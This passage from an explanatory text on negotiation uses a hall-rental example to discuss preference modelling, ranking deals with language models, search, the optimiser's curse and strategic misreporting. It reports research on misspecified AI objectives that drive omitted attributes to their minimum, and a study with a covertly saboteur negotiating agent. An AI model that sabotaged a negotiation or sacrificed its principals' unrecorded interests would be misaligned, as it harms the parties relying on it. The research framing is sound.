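Under strict priority, a party compares two deals on the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties. If the owner put price first, she would take 1,201 euros with no beds over 1,200 euros with finished beds, which few people would want. The rule makes more sense for things a party refuses to trade. A program can discard every deal that violates such a refusal, as GUIDE does with portfolios. In the sacred-values experiments, however, adding money made a concession more offensive, so a refusal may also have to cover combinations, such as a concession made in return for payment.

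A threshold separates acceptable deals from unacceptable ones. The owner's roof repair costs 1,137 euros, so a threshold at that price would rule out all four deals at 900 euros. One of them, 900 euros for three days with the garden open, gets the same score from her points as 1,200 euros for two days with it closed. If she could find the missing 237 euros elsewhere, the threshold would remove a deal she might be happy with. A mediator should therefore ask her what would happen if the price fell just short.

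Conditional preferences let what a party wants on one issue depend on another. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, records them without numbers. The owner's could contain these statements, each of which assumes that everything else stays the same:

- A higher price is better.
- An open garden is better than a closed one.
- If the garden is open, three days are better than two. If it is closed, two are better than three.

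One deal ranks above another if a series of single improvements leads from the second to the first. The owner could start from 1,200 euros for three days with the garden closed, cut the rental to two days, open the garden, and then add back the third day. Each change is an improvement according to her statements, so the long deal ranks above the starting deal. No such series connects the short deal and the long deal, because each is better in one respect and worse in another.

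The network ranks 48 of the 66 pairs of deals and leaves 18 unranked. It is slightly wrong about two-day rentals, since the owner is indifferent to an open garden if the group can't finish. But she never has to give a number, and the ranking doesn't depend on trade-offs she hasn't considered.

A generalised additive model keeps the numbers and gives joint points to issues that interact:

$$u(x) = u_1(\text{price}) + u_2(\text{garden}, \text{length})$$

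This is how the owner's new scores work. The disadvantage is that a party has to rate more items. Two issues with five options each have 25 combinations to rate jointly, compared with 10 options to rate separately, so it makes sense to group only the issues that need it.

A program may be able to find those groups itself. CLEO, Campigotto and colleagues' system for learning from comparisons between pairs of options, represents a scoring function as a set of weighted logical conditions. In their example, a house buyer wants a garden if there are no parks nearby. The owner's function would need 40 points for "garden open and three days" and 10 for "two days". CLEO considers many combinations of the listed attributes and favours functions that use only a few. On problems with only yes-or-no attributes, it did better than a leading Bayesian method, and the researchers credit this to its ability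 to learn such interactions.

However, a condition that predicts the owner's choices may not include her reason for them. CLEO could learn that she likes the combination of an open garden and a third day, but not that she likes it because planting takes three days. If extra helpers then made two days enough, CLEO's scores would be wrong until she had answered more questions.

### When considerations vote

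A mediator who wants to avoid weights could let the considerations vote, so that the deal that does better on most of them wins. Suppose the organiser cares about cost, teaching time in the hall and planting, and compares three deals:

| Deal | Cost | Teaching time in the hall | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 900 euros, two days, garden open | best | worst | middle |
| Q: 1,200 euros, three days, garden closed | middle | best | worst |
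| R: 1,500 euros, three days, garden open | worst | middle | best |

P beats Q on cost and planting, Q beats R on cost and teaching time, and R beats P on teaching time and planting. These preferences form a cycle, so no deal is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in the eighteenth century. A search that always moved to the majority's choice would never end. If it stopped after two comparisons, its result would depend on where it started.

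The organiser's points are 65 for P, 55 for Q and 60 for R, so P ranks first, R second and Q third. Scoring each deal rules out cycles, because if P scores higher than R and R scores higher than Q, P must score higher than Q. Majority rule also makes the result depend on how the mediator lists the considerations. If she split planting into digging and sowing, R would tie with Q instead of losing to it.

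Cycles can also arise among reasons even if every ranking of the deals is consistent. Dietrich and List imagine a buyer choosing between three cars, each with two of three features: being fast, big or environmentally friendly. When the buyer considers only two features at a time, speed outweighs size, size outweighs environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness outweighs speed.

They prove that this can't happen if, for every possible combination of reasons, there is an alternative with exactly those reasons. The three cars don't meet this condition, because none of them has just one feature. A mediator who asks about two considerations at a time could have the same problem, so she should also ask the party to compare some deals with all the considerations in mind.

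### Deals a party can't rank

The owner may be unable to rank some deals even after careful thought. Suppose the choir offers her 1,000 euros for the weekend, and she finds this neither better nor worse than the organiser's long deal. If the two were equally good, 1,010 euros from the choir would be better than the long deal, because it is clearly better than 1,000 euros. But she still finds neither deal better when the choir offers 1,010 euros. So the original two deals aren't equally good, even though neither is better than the other.

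This is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang uses to show that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every case. She calls options that fit none of the three "on a par", while others conclude that they can't be compared at all. Dietrich and List assume that a person can rank every pair, so their work doesn't help with such options.

One reply is that the owner doesn't know which option is better. She may never have heard the choir or seen a finished bed, and more information could settle the question. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely, such as that of someone who has tasted two drinks and still can't say which is nicer, even after a slight improvement to one.

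Another reply is that "better" is vague. There may be no exact price at which the choir becomes the better choice, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. The philosopher John Broome has defended a view of this kind. Chang responds that people can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily without feeling they have missed anything, whereas someone who picks a career by tossing a coin seems to have left a real question unanswered. But the two cases may feel different only because choosing a career matters more than deciding whether someone is bald.

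The mediator doesn't have to resolve this dispute. If the owner can't decide because she knows too little, information should help, so the mediator can offer her a visit to a choir rehearsal and see whether she makes up her mind. If she still can't, the ranking has a gap between the two deals, and the search must not treat it as a tie. If it did, it might replace an offer of 1,010 euros from the choir with the long deal, and then replace the long deal with an offer of 1,000 euros from the choir. Neither exchange would look like a loss, but the owner would end up ten euros poorer.

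A safer method represents the gap by a range of scoring functions and ranks one deal above another only if all of them agree. Suppose the owner is sure only that finished beds are worth between 15 and 45 points. The long deal is then worth 45 to 75, so she can't rank it against the short deal, which is worth 60. Only six of the 66 pairs of deals are unsettled in this way. The deal at 1,500 euros for three days with the garden open is worth at least 65 and comes first for every value in that range.

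The calculation is similar to the one for a mediator who hasn't yet asked enough questions, but more questions may not narrow this range, because the owner herself has no more exact answer. If the range leaves the final choice between two deals open, the search should present both and let her decide. It should also count a change as a Pareto improvement only if no party's range leaves that in doubt.

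### Letting a language model compare deals

Soumalias and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of timetables on a student's behalf. A mediator could turn the owner's card into a ranking of deals the same way, by asking a language model which deal in each pair she would prefer.

First, the program may have to decide which values are relevant. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a 57-item questionnaire to calculate how important each of 19 values is to a person, relative to that person's own average. When the person asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies importance by relevance and uses the two values with the highest results. For example, if a person asking about their garden scored 1.5 for achievement, 1.2 for nature and 0.8 for security, and the model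 rated the relevance of these values as 0, 1 and 0.5, the results would be 0, 1.2 and 0.4, so the system would use nature and security.

In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests, responses matched people's value profiles better with this selection than when the language model received the whole profile. But they aimed to make advice reflect a person's priorities, and they say they weren't trying to predict choices. Two values may also be too few for a negotiation, where a party could refuse to sign because of the third.

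To turn comparisons into a ranking, a program can use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each deal $i$ a score $s_i$, and the probability that deal $i$ beats deal $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The program chooses the scores that make the observed judgements most likely. An option that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. So if the language model prefers A to B with a probability of 73%, and B to C with the same probability, it should prefer A to C with a probability of 88%. If it gives 60% instead, no set of scores fits all three probabilities exactly, and the program uses the scores that fit best overall.

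Language models can also favour whichever option comes first. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging. If a model prefers the long deal with a probability of 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, they would use 70%. Comparing every pair of twelve deals this way takes 132 questions. With millions of deals, the program could compare only a sample and would need a rule for scoring the rest, which would again have to account for how issues interact.

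### How consistent the judgements are

Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models as judges of written text. For summaries of news articles, they combined the models' judgements into a ranking and compared it with human scores. The rank correlation was 0.45 with simple averages and 0.49 with Bradley–Terry scores. It rose to 0.505 when the method also estimated each judge's reliability and gave less weight to the less reliable judges.

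For some individual models, recording only which summary won worked better than using the stated probabilities. One model's correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.51 with wins alone and 0.45 with probabilities. A model may therefore pick the deal that suits the owner better without giving a sensible probability that its choice is right.

The judges also produced many cycles. When they judged which chat responses were most engaging, the average cycle rate, a measure of how many groups of three contain a cycle, was 0.44. Each conversation had six responses, which form 20 groups of three. If the order of presentation never changed a verdict, at most 8 of those groups (0.40) could contain a cycle, so part of the observed rate probably comes from order effects. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also identifies order effects as a key cause of cycles, and finds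 that comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry scores brings rankings closer to human ones.

The most relevant evidence for negotiation concerns money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item, and for how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

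A model's answers about what a party would pay should agree with each other. Suppose a model estimates that the organiser would pay at most 1,300 euros for a two-day rental with the garden and 1,000 without it, which makes the garden worth 300 euros to him. If the same model estimates 450 euros when asked to compare the two rentals directly, a program can't determine whether he would accept a surcharge of 400.

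Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreement from random variation, and looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the answers. They didn't assume additive scoring, so interactions between features can't explain a poor fit. For every model, they could reject the claim that one set of values fits the answers in each of nine test groups. They rejected it in all nine groups for five models and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

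In 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave values that differed by more than chance would explain. In 2% to 12.5%, the two sets of values clearly favoured opposite offers. GPT-5.5 had one such reversal in 48 comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 had six, so using a recent model doesn't necessarily prevent them. In most cases, the wording of the question would change the estimated size of the gain but not the choice. That still matters when a program uses the estimate to decide how much to concede.

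People are inconsistent too, like the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. According to research that Ford and colleagues cite, people's cycles occur mostly among options they value almost equally, and serious violations are rare once researchers allow for random error. This study didn't test people on the same questions, so it doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they represent.

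### Whether the judgements match the people

A language model can be consistent and still misjudge the owner's preferences. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) compares human evaluators with two language models. GPT-4o was much more consistent than the people, with an unexplained error of 0.32 compared with 1.25, but its preferences differed from theirs. Part of the gap in consistency arises because the human figure combines many people with different preferences, while GPT-4o's comes from a single model.

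Even a careful human reader may be a poor standard for judging what an absent client prefers. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the authors read profiles of students and judged which of two answers each student would rather receive. They agreed with each other in 55% of the cases that were hardest for the language model and 82% of those where it was most confident. The model disagreed with them about as often as they disagreed with each other. This suggests that the model reads a profile about as well as a person does, but nobody asked the students described in the profiles which answers they preferred.

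*AI and My Values* (2026) compares a language model's estimates of people's values with their own survey answers. The model inferred from casual conversations how important 19 values were to each participant. On a six-point scale, its estimates matched the survey answers exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Random numbers would give 17% and 44%, so the estimates were better than chance but far from accurate. They were worse for values that hadn't come up in the conversations. The survey answers weren't fully reliable either, since one participant realised from the model's answers that she had misread some questions.

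A written description can hold much of this information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), language models summarised people's values from examples of their ratings, and the summaries kept at least 70% of the information in those examples that was useful for predicting further ratings. The summaries were more informative than demographic details. The study did not ask people how well the profiles represent them, and leaves that to future work. None of these results shows how often a model would rank the deals in a negotiation the way a party would.

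### Checking the ranking with the party

The mediator could show the owner a full ranking of twelve deals, but with thousands she has to choose which comparisons to check. The most useful are between deals that plausible rules put in different orders. Asking whether the owner prefers the long deal or the short deal would expose the mistake in her old table. The owner should answer before she sees the program's ranking, since she might otherwise just agree with it.

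If the program also gives its reason, her objection shows which step went wrong. Suppose it ranked the long deal first because the group would finish the beds:

| The owner's objection | What the mediator should change |
|---|---|
| "He's bringing twenty people, so two days will be enough." | The prediction |
| "I'd be glad to have half of the beds planted." | The list of considerations |
| "Finished beds aren't worth giving up 300 euros." | The weight: the beds must be worth less than 30 points, not 40 |

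If she said only that the ranking was wrong, a program might lower the weight it gives to the beds when it should have corrected its prediction. Her next answers would then seem to contradict the new weight.

### Has anyone tested the whole process?

No one seems to have published a study that turns real parties' recorded values into a ranking of multi-issue deals and then checks the ranking with those parties. Existing tests cover parts of this process. Li and colleagues interviewed real people but predicted only yes-or-no answers. Soumalias and colleagues ranked timetables, but for simulated students. In Anthropic's market, agents traded for employees who hadn't first checked a ranking of possible deals.

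Systems such as LISTEN, which Ford and colleagues describe, turn a written description of what someone wants into a scoring function and use it to choose among options. They advise one person, so they don't need to handle a second party or a history of offers.

The moral graph study has the best record of real people's values, but it doesn't use them to rank deals. Edelman and colleagues note that the method doesn't include using the winning values to generate or select a chatbot's replies.

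## Searching for a deal with an imperfect ranking

Once the mediator has a ranking or a set of scores for each party, she can look for a deal. This table gives the owner's corrected points, then the organiser's, for all twelve deals. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume both parties score their fallbacks at zero.

| | 900 euros | 1,200 euros | 1,500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days, garden closed | 10, 40 | 40, 20 | 60, 0 |
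| Two days, garden open | 10, 65 | 40, 45 | 60, 25 |
| Three days, garden closed | 0, 75 | 30, 55 | 50, 35 |
| Three days, garden open | 40, 100 | 70, 80 | 90, 60 |

### What rankings alone can settle

The mediator can find the Pareto-optimal deals by knowing only which of any two deals each party prefers. At every price, both parties prefer three days with the garden open to any other combination, which rules out nine deals. The remaining three differ only in price, and changing the price helps one party at the other's expense.

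The rankings have to be right, though. The owner's old table gave 100 points to a deal of 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open, so that deal would have stayed on the list even though both parties would be better off adding a third day at the same price.

Rankings can also narrow three deals down to one. In *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018) argue that people find it easier to rank deals than to score them. They study a procedure in which two parties take turns proposing deals. Neither party can propose a deal that has already been proposed, and if they refuse every earlier offer, they must accept the last deal left. With three deals, each party can refuse one, so the owner can avoid 900 euros and the organiser 1,500. If both know each other's rankings and play well, they end up at 1,200.

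Erlich and colleagues show that well-informed parties always reach a Pareto-optimal deal this way. The Rational Compromise rule could also select this deal. Under that rule, both parties go down their rankings one place at a time until some deal is acceptable to both.

The procedure assumes that each party prefers any deal to none. Its result also depends on which deals are on the list. Suppose the mediator adds three-day rentals with the garden open at 1,000 and 1,100 euros. Each party can now refuse two deals, and they end up at 1,100 euros even though nobody's preferences have changed. So whoever draws up the list has some control over the price.

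### Adding and multiplying scores

A mediator who wants the deal with the greatest total value adds up the two parties' scores. With three days and the garden open, 1,200 and 1,500 euros tie at 150 points, and 900 euros gets 140. But if the owner doubled all her scores, 1,500 euros would win by 240 to 220. The sum is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to both parties. One way to ensure this is to measure both parties' gains in money, but then a euro counts the same for a rich party as for a poor one.

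The Nash bargaining solution avoids the problem because it maximises a product instead. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the scores of the fallbacks, this Nash product is

$$N(x) = (u_1(x) - d_1)(u_2(x) - d_2)$$

With both fallbacks at zero, 1,200 euros has the higher product, 5,600 against 5,400, as before. Doubling the owner's scores would double every product and leave the order unchanged.

John Nash proved in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions. It picks a Pareto-optimal deal, treats the parties alike if their positions are alike, doesn't depend on the scale each party uses, and picks the same deal if some of the others are removed. The turn-taking procedure fails the last condition, because it leads to 1,100 euros with all five prices on the list but to 1,000 if 1,200 and 1,500 are removed. Nash's proof also assumes that the parties can settle on something between the listed deals,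 for instance by a lottery. If the owner and the organiser could agree on any price, and their points changed along a straight line, the sum would be 150 at every price from 1,200 to 1,500 euros, but the product would be highest at 1,275 euros, where each party has 75 points.

However, a ranking is not enough to calculate the product. If 1,200 euros were worth 25 points to the owner instead of 30, she would still rank the three prices in the same order, but 1,500 euros would have the higher product, at 5,400 against 5,200.

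It also needs accurate fallbacks. If renting to the choir is worth more than 10 points to the owner, the product again favours 1,500 euros, for example by 3,600 to 3,200 at 30 points. A mediator who never asks about the choir could recommend a price 300 euros too low by her own rule. Some people may also object to the rule itself, because it gives better terms to a party with a better alternative, whether or not that party needs them.

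### Searching a large space

The simplest method is exhaustive search, in which a program scores every deal. At a million deals per second, the 9,765,625 deals in the earlier example take about ten seconds. With twenty issues instead of ten, there are 95 trillion deals, and scoring them all would take three years.

If both parties use additive scores, the program can find the highest sum without checking every deal, because it can choose the best option on each issue separately. The owner scores the garden and the length jointly, so the program would have to treat those two as one issue. This shortcut doesn't work for the Nash product, because the effect of one more point for the owner on the product depends on how many points the organiser has.

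Evolutionary search checks only a small part of the space of possible deals. A program starts with random deals, combines them, for example by taking the price from one and the length from another, and occasionally changes them at random. It keeps the better deals and repeats the process. Bagga and colleagues used an evolutionary method called NSGA-II, which is designed to find a varied set of deals that are close to Pareto optimal. Their agent then chose one with TOPSIS, which favours options close to the best available scores and far from the worst. The agent had to estimate the other side's scores, partly from how often each option appeared in that side's offers, so a deal that was Pareto optimal by its estimates might not actually be.

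A human mediator can work from a single draft instead, which Fisher and Ury call the one-text procedure. She shows both parties the draft, asks what is wrong with it, and revises it until she can't improve it. In a simple version, she changes one issue at a time and keeps the change if neither party objects. Starting from 1,200 euros for two days with the garden closed, she could open the garden, which the organiser likes and the owner doesn't mind. She could then add a third day, which both like. After that, any other change would make the deal worse for at least one party, so she stops at 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open.

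This method needs no scores, and the parties only have to think about the drafts they see. But it can get stuck. Suppose the owner hated half-dug beds so much that she preferred two days with the garden closed to two days with it open. She would refuse to open the garden, and she would also refuse a third day while it was closed. The mediator could not get past the first draft, although both parties would prefer a draft with both changes. The mediator could try changing two issues at once, but with ten issues of five options each, there are 720 ways to do that, compared with 40 ways to change a single issue.

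The final deal also depends on the starting draft. Whether the mediator starts at 1,500 euros or 900, the same steps lead to a three-day rental with the garden open, and the price stays where it started because one party objects to any change in it.

### Why the best-looking deal disappoints

Suppose ten deals are all worth 60 points to the owner, but the recorded scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest recorded score will be about 68, which is 1.5 standard deviations too high. With 100 equally good deals, it will be about 73, or 2.5 standard deviations too high. This happens even though the errors average out to zero, because a search for the highest score tends to find a deal whose error is favourable.

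James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. If $\hat{u}(x)$ is the recorded score, $u(x)$ the true one and $x^*$ the deal with the highest recorded score, the expected disappointment is

$$E[\hat{u}(x^*) - u(x^*)]$$

The effect is smaller when some deals are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, give results for three options, measured in standard deviations of the error:

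| Gap between the options' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper understated the problem because of a simulation error. For a gap of one, it reported a disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Overrating the winner doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the deals are equally good, the owner loses nothing by taking the most overrated one. But overrating can hurt her when she compares the winner with an option whose value she knows more accurately. Suppose she has rented to the choir before and knows that it is worth 64 points to her. The best of the ten deals appears to be worth 68, so she signs it, but it is really worth 60 and she ends up 4 points worse off than with the choir.

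The curse can also distort the choice between deals when some scores are less certain than others. An unfamiliar option, such as planting in tubs, is harder to score accurately than one the owner has tried, so it is more likely to rank first by luck.

In practice, the errors in different deals' scores are rarely independent. With additive scoring, a mistake in the points for an open garden affects every deal with an open garden by the same amount. The winning deal is then less overrated than it would be with independent errors, but it is still overrated because the search can pick the most overrated option on each issue. If there are ten issues, each with five equally good options, and all the points contain errors of the same typical size, the winning deal will be overrated by about 3.7 standard deviations of a deal's total error. The figure would be about 5.3 if each of the nearly ten million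 possible deals had its own independent error.

### When something is missing from the scores

An omission can do more damage than random error, because a search does not protect anything the scores leave out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a program whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the program settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the program could take resources from that attribute and use them to improve one in its objective.

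One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and quality, and the other two can fall to zero, revenue and quality each rise to about 7.1 but the total drops to about 14.

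The loss can be much greater if the missing attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for the person, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. Improving the included attributes may help at first, but the harm from neglecting the missing ones eventually exceeds the benefit.

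In the rental, suppose that having the group water the beds in August would add 25 points to the owner's score and take 5 from the organiser's. Adding watering to a deal of 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open raises the owner's score from 70 to 95 and lowers the organiser's from 80 to 75, so the Nash product rises from 5,600 to 7,125. But if nobody has recorded that the owner cares about watering, it seems only to lower the organiser's score, and the search will leave it out of every deal.

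The unlimited loss is less relevant to a search through twelve listed deals. Dry beds could disappoint the owner, but the list limits how bad the result can be. The theorem is more worrying for programs that write new terms, especially if each party's agent keeps looking for concessions that seem harmless to the other side.

### Protecting the parties from errors

A mediator can allow for the optimiser's curse by shrinking uncertain scores towards the average for similar deals. If the true values of such deals have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a recorded score $\hat{u}$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted score is

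$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(\hat{u} - m)$$

Suppose comparable deals average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A familiar deal has a recorded score of 70 and an error of about 5 points, so its score shrinks toward the average, to 66. A deal with tubs has a recorded score of 74 but an error of about 10 points, so its score shrinks to 62 and the familiar deal ranks higher. If all the scores are equally uncertain and share the same average, shrinking doesn't change their order, but it makes the comparison with a well-known fallback fairer.

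Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author co-wrote an article with a similar approach, published a year after theirs. These adjustments require a reasonable estimate of what comparable deals are worth, which a mediator may not have for a party she has just met. They also can't correct for something missing from every score.

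Robust choice means looking for a deal that does acceptably well across all the scores a party might have. Suppose, as before, that the owner can only say that finished beds are worth between 15 and 45 points. The Nash product is higher at 1,500 euros if they are worth less than 30 points, and at 1,200 euros if they are worth more. At 15 points, the products are 3,900 for 1,500 euros and 3,600 for 1,200, so a mediator who wants the highest guaranteed product would choose 1,500 euros. The largest possible regret, measured by the product, is 300 for both prices, so minimising it wouldn't settle the choice. Caution also favours one party here, since the organiser would pay 300 euros more because the owner's preferences are uncertain.

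When the top deals are this close, the mediator can show the parties several and let them choose. These deals should differ in more than price. The three Pareto-optimal deals all have an open garden, so all would be poor choices if the owner's score for the garden were wrong. Adding the best deal with a closed garden, 1,500 euros for three days, gives her a chance to notice such a mistake.

The mediator should also ask each party about the winning deal again before anyone signs. The owner's recorded score for it is probably too high because the search picked that deal for its high score. A fresh answer avoids this problem if the mediator doesn't show her the old score first. The most useful question is whether she would rather have this deal or the choir. The mediator can also ask what might go wrong, which could remind her about watering.

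Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two further protections. The first is to hold everything outside the objective at its current level, so that any recorded gain is real. A contract could do some of this by requiring the group to leave the hall and grounds as it found them. But the researchers admit that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. The second is to let the person revise the objective as the world changes, always including the attributes that matter most to her at that point. Under their assumptions, this guarantees improvement as long as each step is small and the program doesn't waste resources. In a negotiation, the mediator could ask for new reactions after every few changes to the draft.

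### Do language models use preferences well?

A language model can't bargain well just because someone has given it the right preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this in May 2026 by having two agents negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and the researchers randomly assigned each agent's points. In some conditions, an agent also received a summary that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and a score of 0 meant the fallback and 1 the agent's ideal deal:

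| Who received the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's average score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is less certain. These averages may also leave out failed talks, as the averages in the paper's other experiment do. If so, counting each failure as zero would eliminate the buyer's gain and nearly double the seller's loss.

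The agents understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues compared the agents' written reasoning with the other side's true priorities, and informed buyers were more than 70% accurate about those priorities by the middle of the talks. But the agents often gave the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return. When the two sides disagreed about a feature such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

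The opening price also predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price. The single-draft mediator has a similar weakness, but she keeps only changes that neither party minds.

The researchers then required agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give up and something to demand. When both sides had the information, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and didn't bring the deals closer to Pareto optimal. Plans that made sense alone could work against each other. In one example, the buyer offered a higher down payment for a better trade-in price, and the seller answered with a trade that took back the better price.

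The instructions may have encouraged generosity. They told the agents that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than the fallback was better than none. The fallback was worth no more than the worst possible contract. But the instructions also told informed agents to use the other side's priorities to get as much as possible for themselves. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again did better when the seller was informed, by 0.070, and the seller's score fell by only 0.016.

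The results are more encouraging for a mediator, because informing both agents brought their deals closer to Pareto optimal, reducing the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053. Knowing each other's preferences seems to have helped the agents find better deals, even though this knowledge didn't reliably help the agent that had it.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested 13 models in exercises from business-school negotiation courses. Each negotiator knew its own payoffs and fallback but not the other side's. In a job negotiation with several issues, the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and measured what share of the largest possible joint gain the pair achieved. They then repeated the test with extra steps that made the model track the talks, infer the other side's preferences and plan its next moves. These are some of the results:

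| Negotiators | Without the extra steps | With the extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| Business students (23 pairs) | 0.874 | |

The weaker models improved most, which suggests that structured reasoning about preferences can help. MIT Sloan reports that the overall winner of the warmth competition worked through trade-offs and the other side's priorities before making offers. These results don't necessarily conflict with the car experiment, where the agents already knew the preferences and had to plan a separate trade for every offer. In the extra steps, the agent also planned its wider strategy, and this test measured joint gain rather than the advantage to one side.

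GPT-5 also negotiated against students who had taken the course. When they negotiated only over price, it got 60.3% of the joint gain on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, it got 46.2% even with the extra steps, though the difference from the students' share could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on trading across issues.

Some models also struggled with arithmetic. Across the benchmark's contests between models, GPT-5.2 scored 100% for accurate calculation, while GPT-4.1 scored 5.4%. In negotiations with several issues, the extra steps reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because it had more text to keep track of. An ordinary program can add up points without these mistakes, so it makes sense to have it score the deals and leave the conversation to the language model.

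*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Five agents negotiated over five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The others could usually identify it within a few games, but this didn't significantly improve their results unless the researchers told them how to use the information. With that guidance, the share of games ending in agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points.

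In baseline games, which used no estimates of trust, some agents also accepted deals worth less than their own fallbacks. GPT-5.4-Mini did so in 67.8% of its agreements without extended reasoning and 14.7% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 0.5%. A program could block such mistakes by comparing each proposed deal with the agent's fallback before the agent votes. None of these three studies includes the strongest models available in autumn 2026, which may make better use of what they know about preferences.

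## When a party gains by misstating what it values

So far, every error in the owner's scores has been an honest one, but she could also misstate them on purpose. Her true points for the three prices are 0, 30 and 50. Suppose she tells the mediator that 1,200 euros is worth only 10 points to her, and the mediator recommends the deal with the highest Nash product, as before. These are the products for three days with the garden open:

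| | 900 euros | 1,200 euros | 1,500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her true points | 4,000 | 5,600 | 5,400 |
| With 1,200 euros reported as 10 points | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,400 |

The recommended price rises to 1,500 euros. The owner's true score rises from 70 to 90, and the organiser's falls from 80 to 60.

A much smaller lie, one that nobody could tell from an honest mistake, would also have worked. If she had reported 27 points instead of 30, the product for 1,200 euros would have been 5,360, still below 5,400.

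The bigger lie is risky unless she knows the organiser's points. Suppose the price matters more to him than she thinks, and he gives the three prices 80, 50 and 0 points, leaving 20 for the length and the garden. An honest report from her would lead to 1,200 euros, and so would reporting 27 points. Reporting 10 points would lead to 900 euros, by 4,000 to 3,500, and her true score would fall from 70 to 40.

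The organiser can do the same. If he claims to care only about the price, with 100 points for 900 euros, 50 for 1,200 and none for 1,500, the mediator will recommend 900 euros and he gets his ideal deal. But if the owner also claims to care only about the price, with the points reversed, all four deals at 1,200 euros have the same product. By lying to get a better price, they have both hidden how much they value the number of days and the use of the garden. The search could therefore pick two days with the garden closed, truly worth 40 to her and 20 to him, as easily as three days with the garden open, worth 70 and 80.

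### What no procedure can guarantee

One might hope for a cleverer rule than the Nash product, under which honesty always pays. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that even in a very simple negotiation, such a rule has to give up something else. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. It assumes that

- each party knows what the item is worth to it in money, but knows only the probabilities for the other;
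- the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range;
- the ranges overlap, so either party might value the item more;
- each party cares only about its average gain in money, a condition economists call quasi-linear utility.

No procedure can then have all four of these properties:

1. Honesty is each party's best strategy if the other is honest.
2. Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
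3. No outsider puts in money.
4. The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

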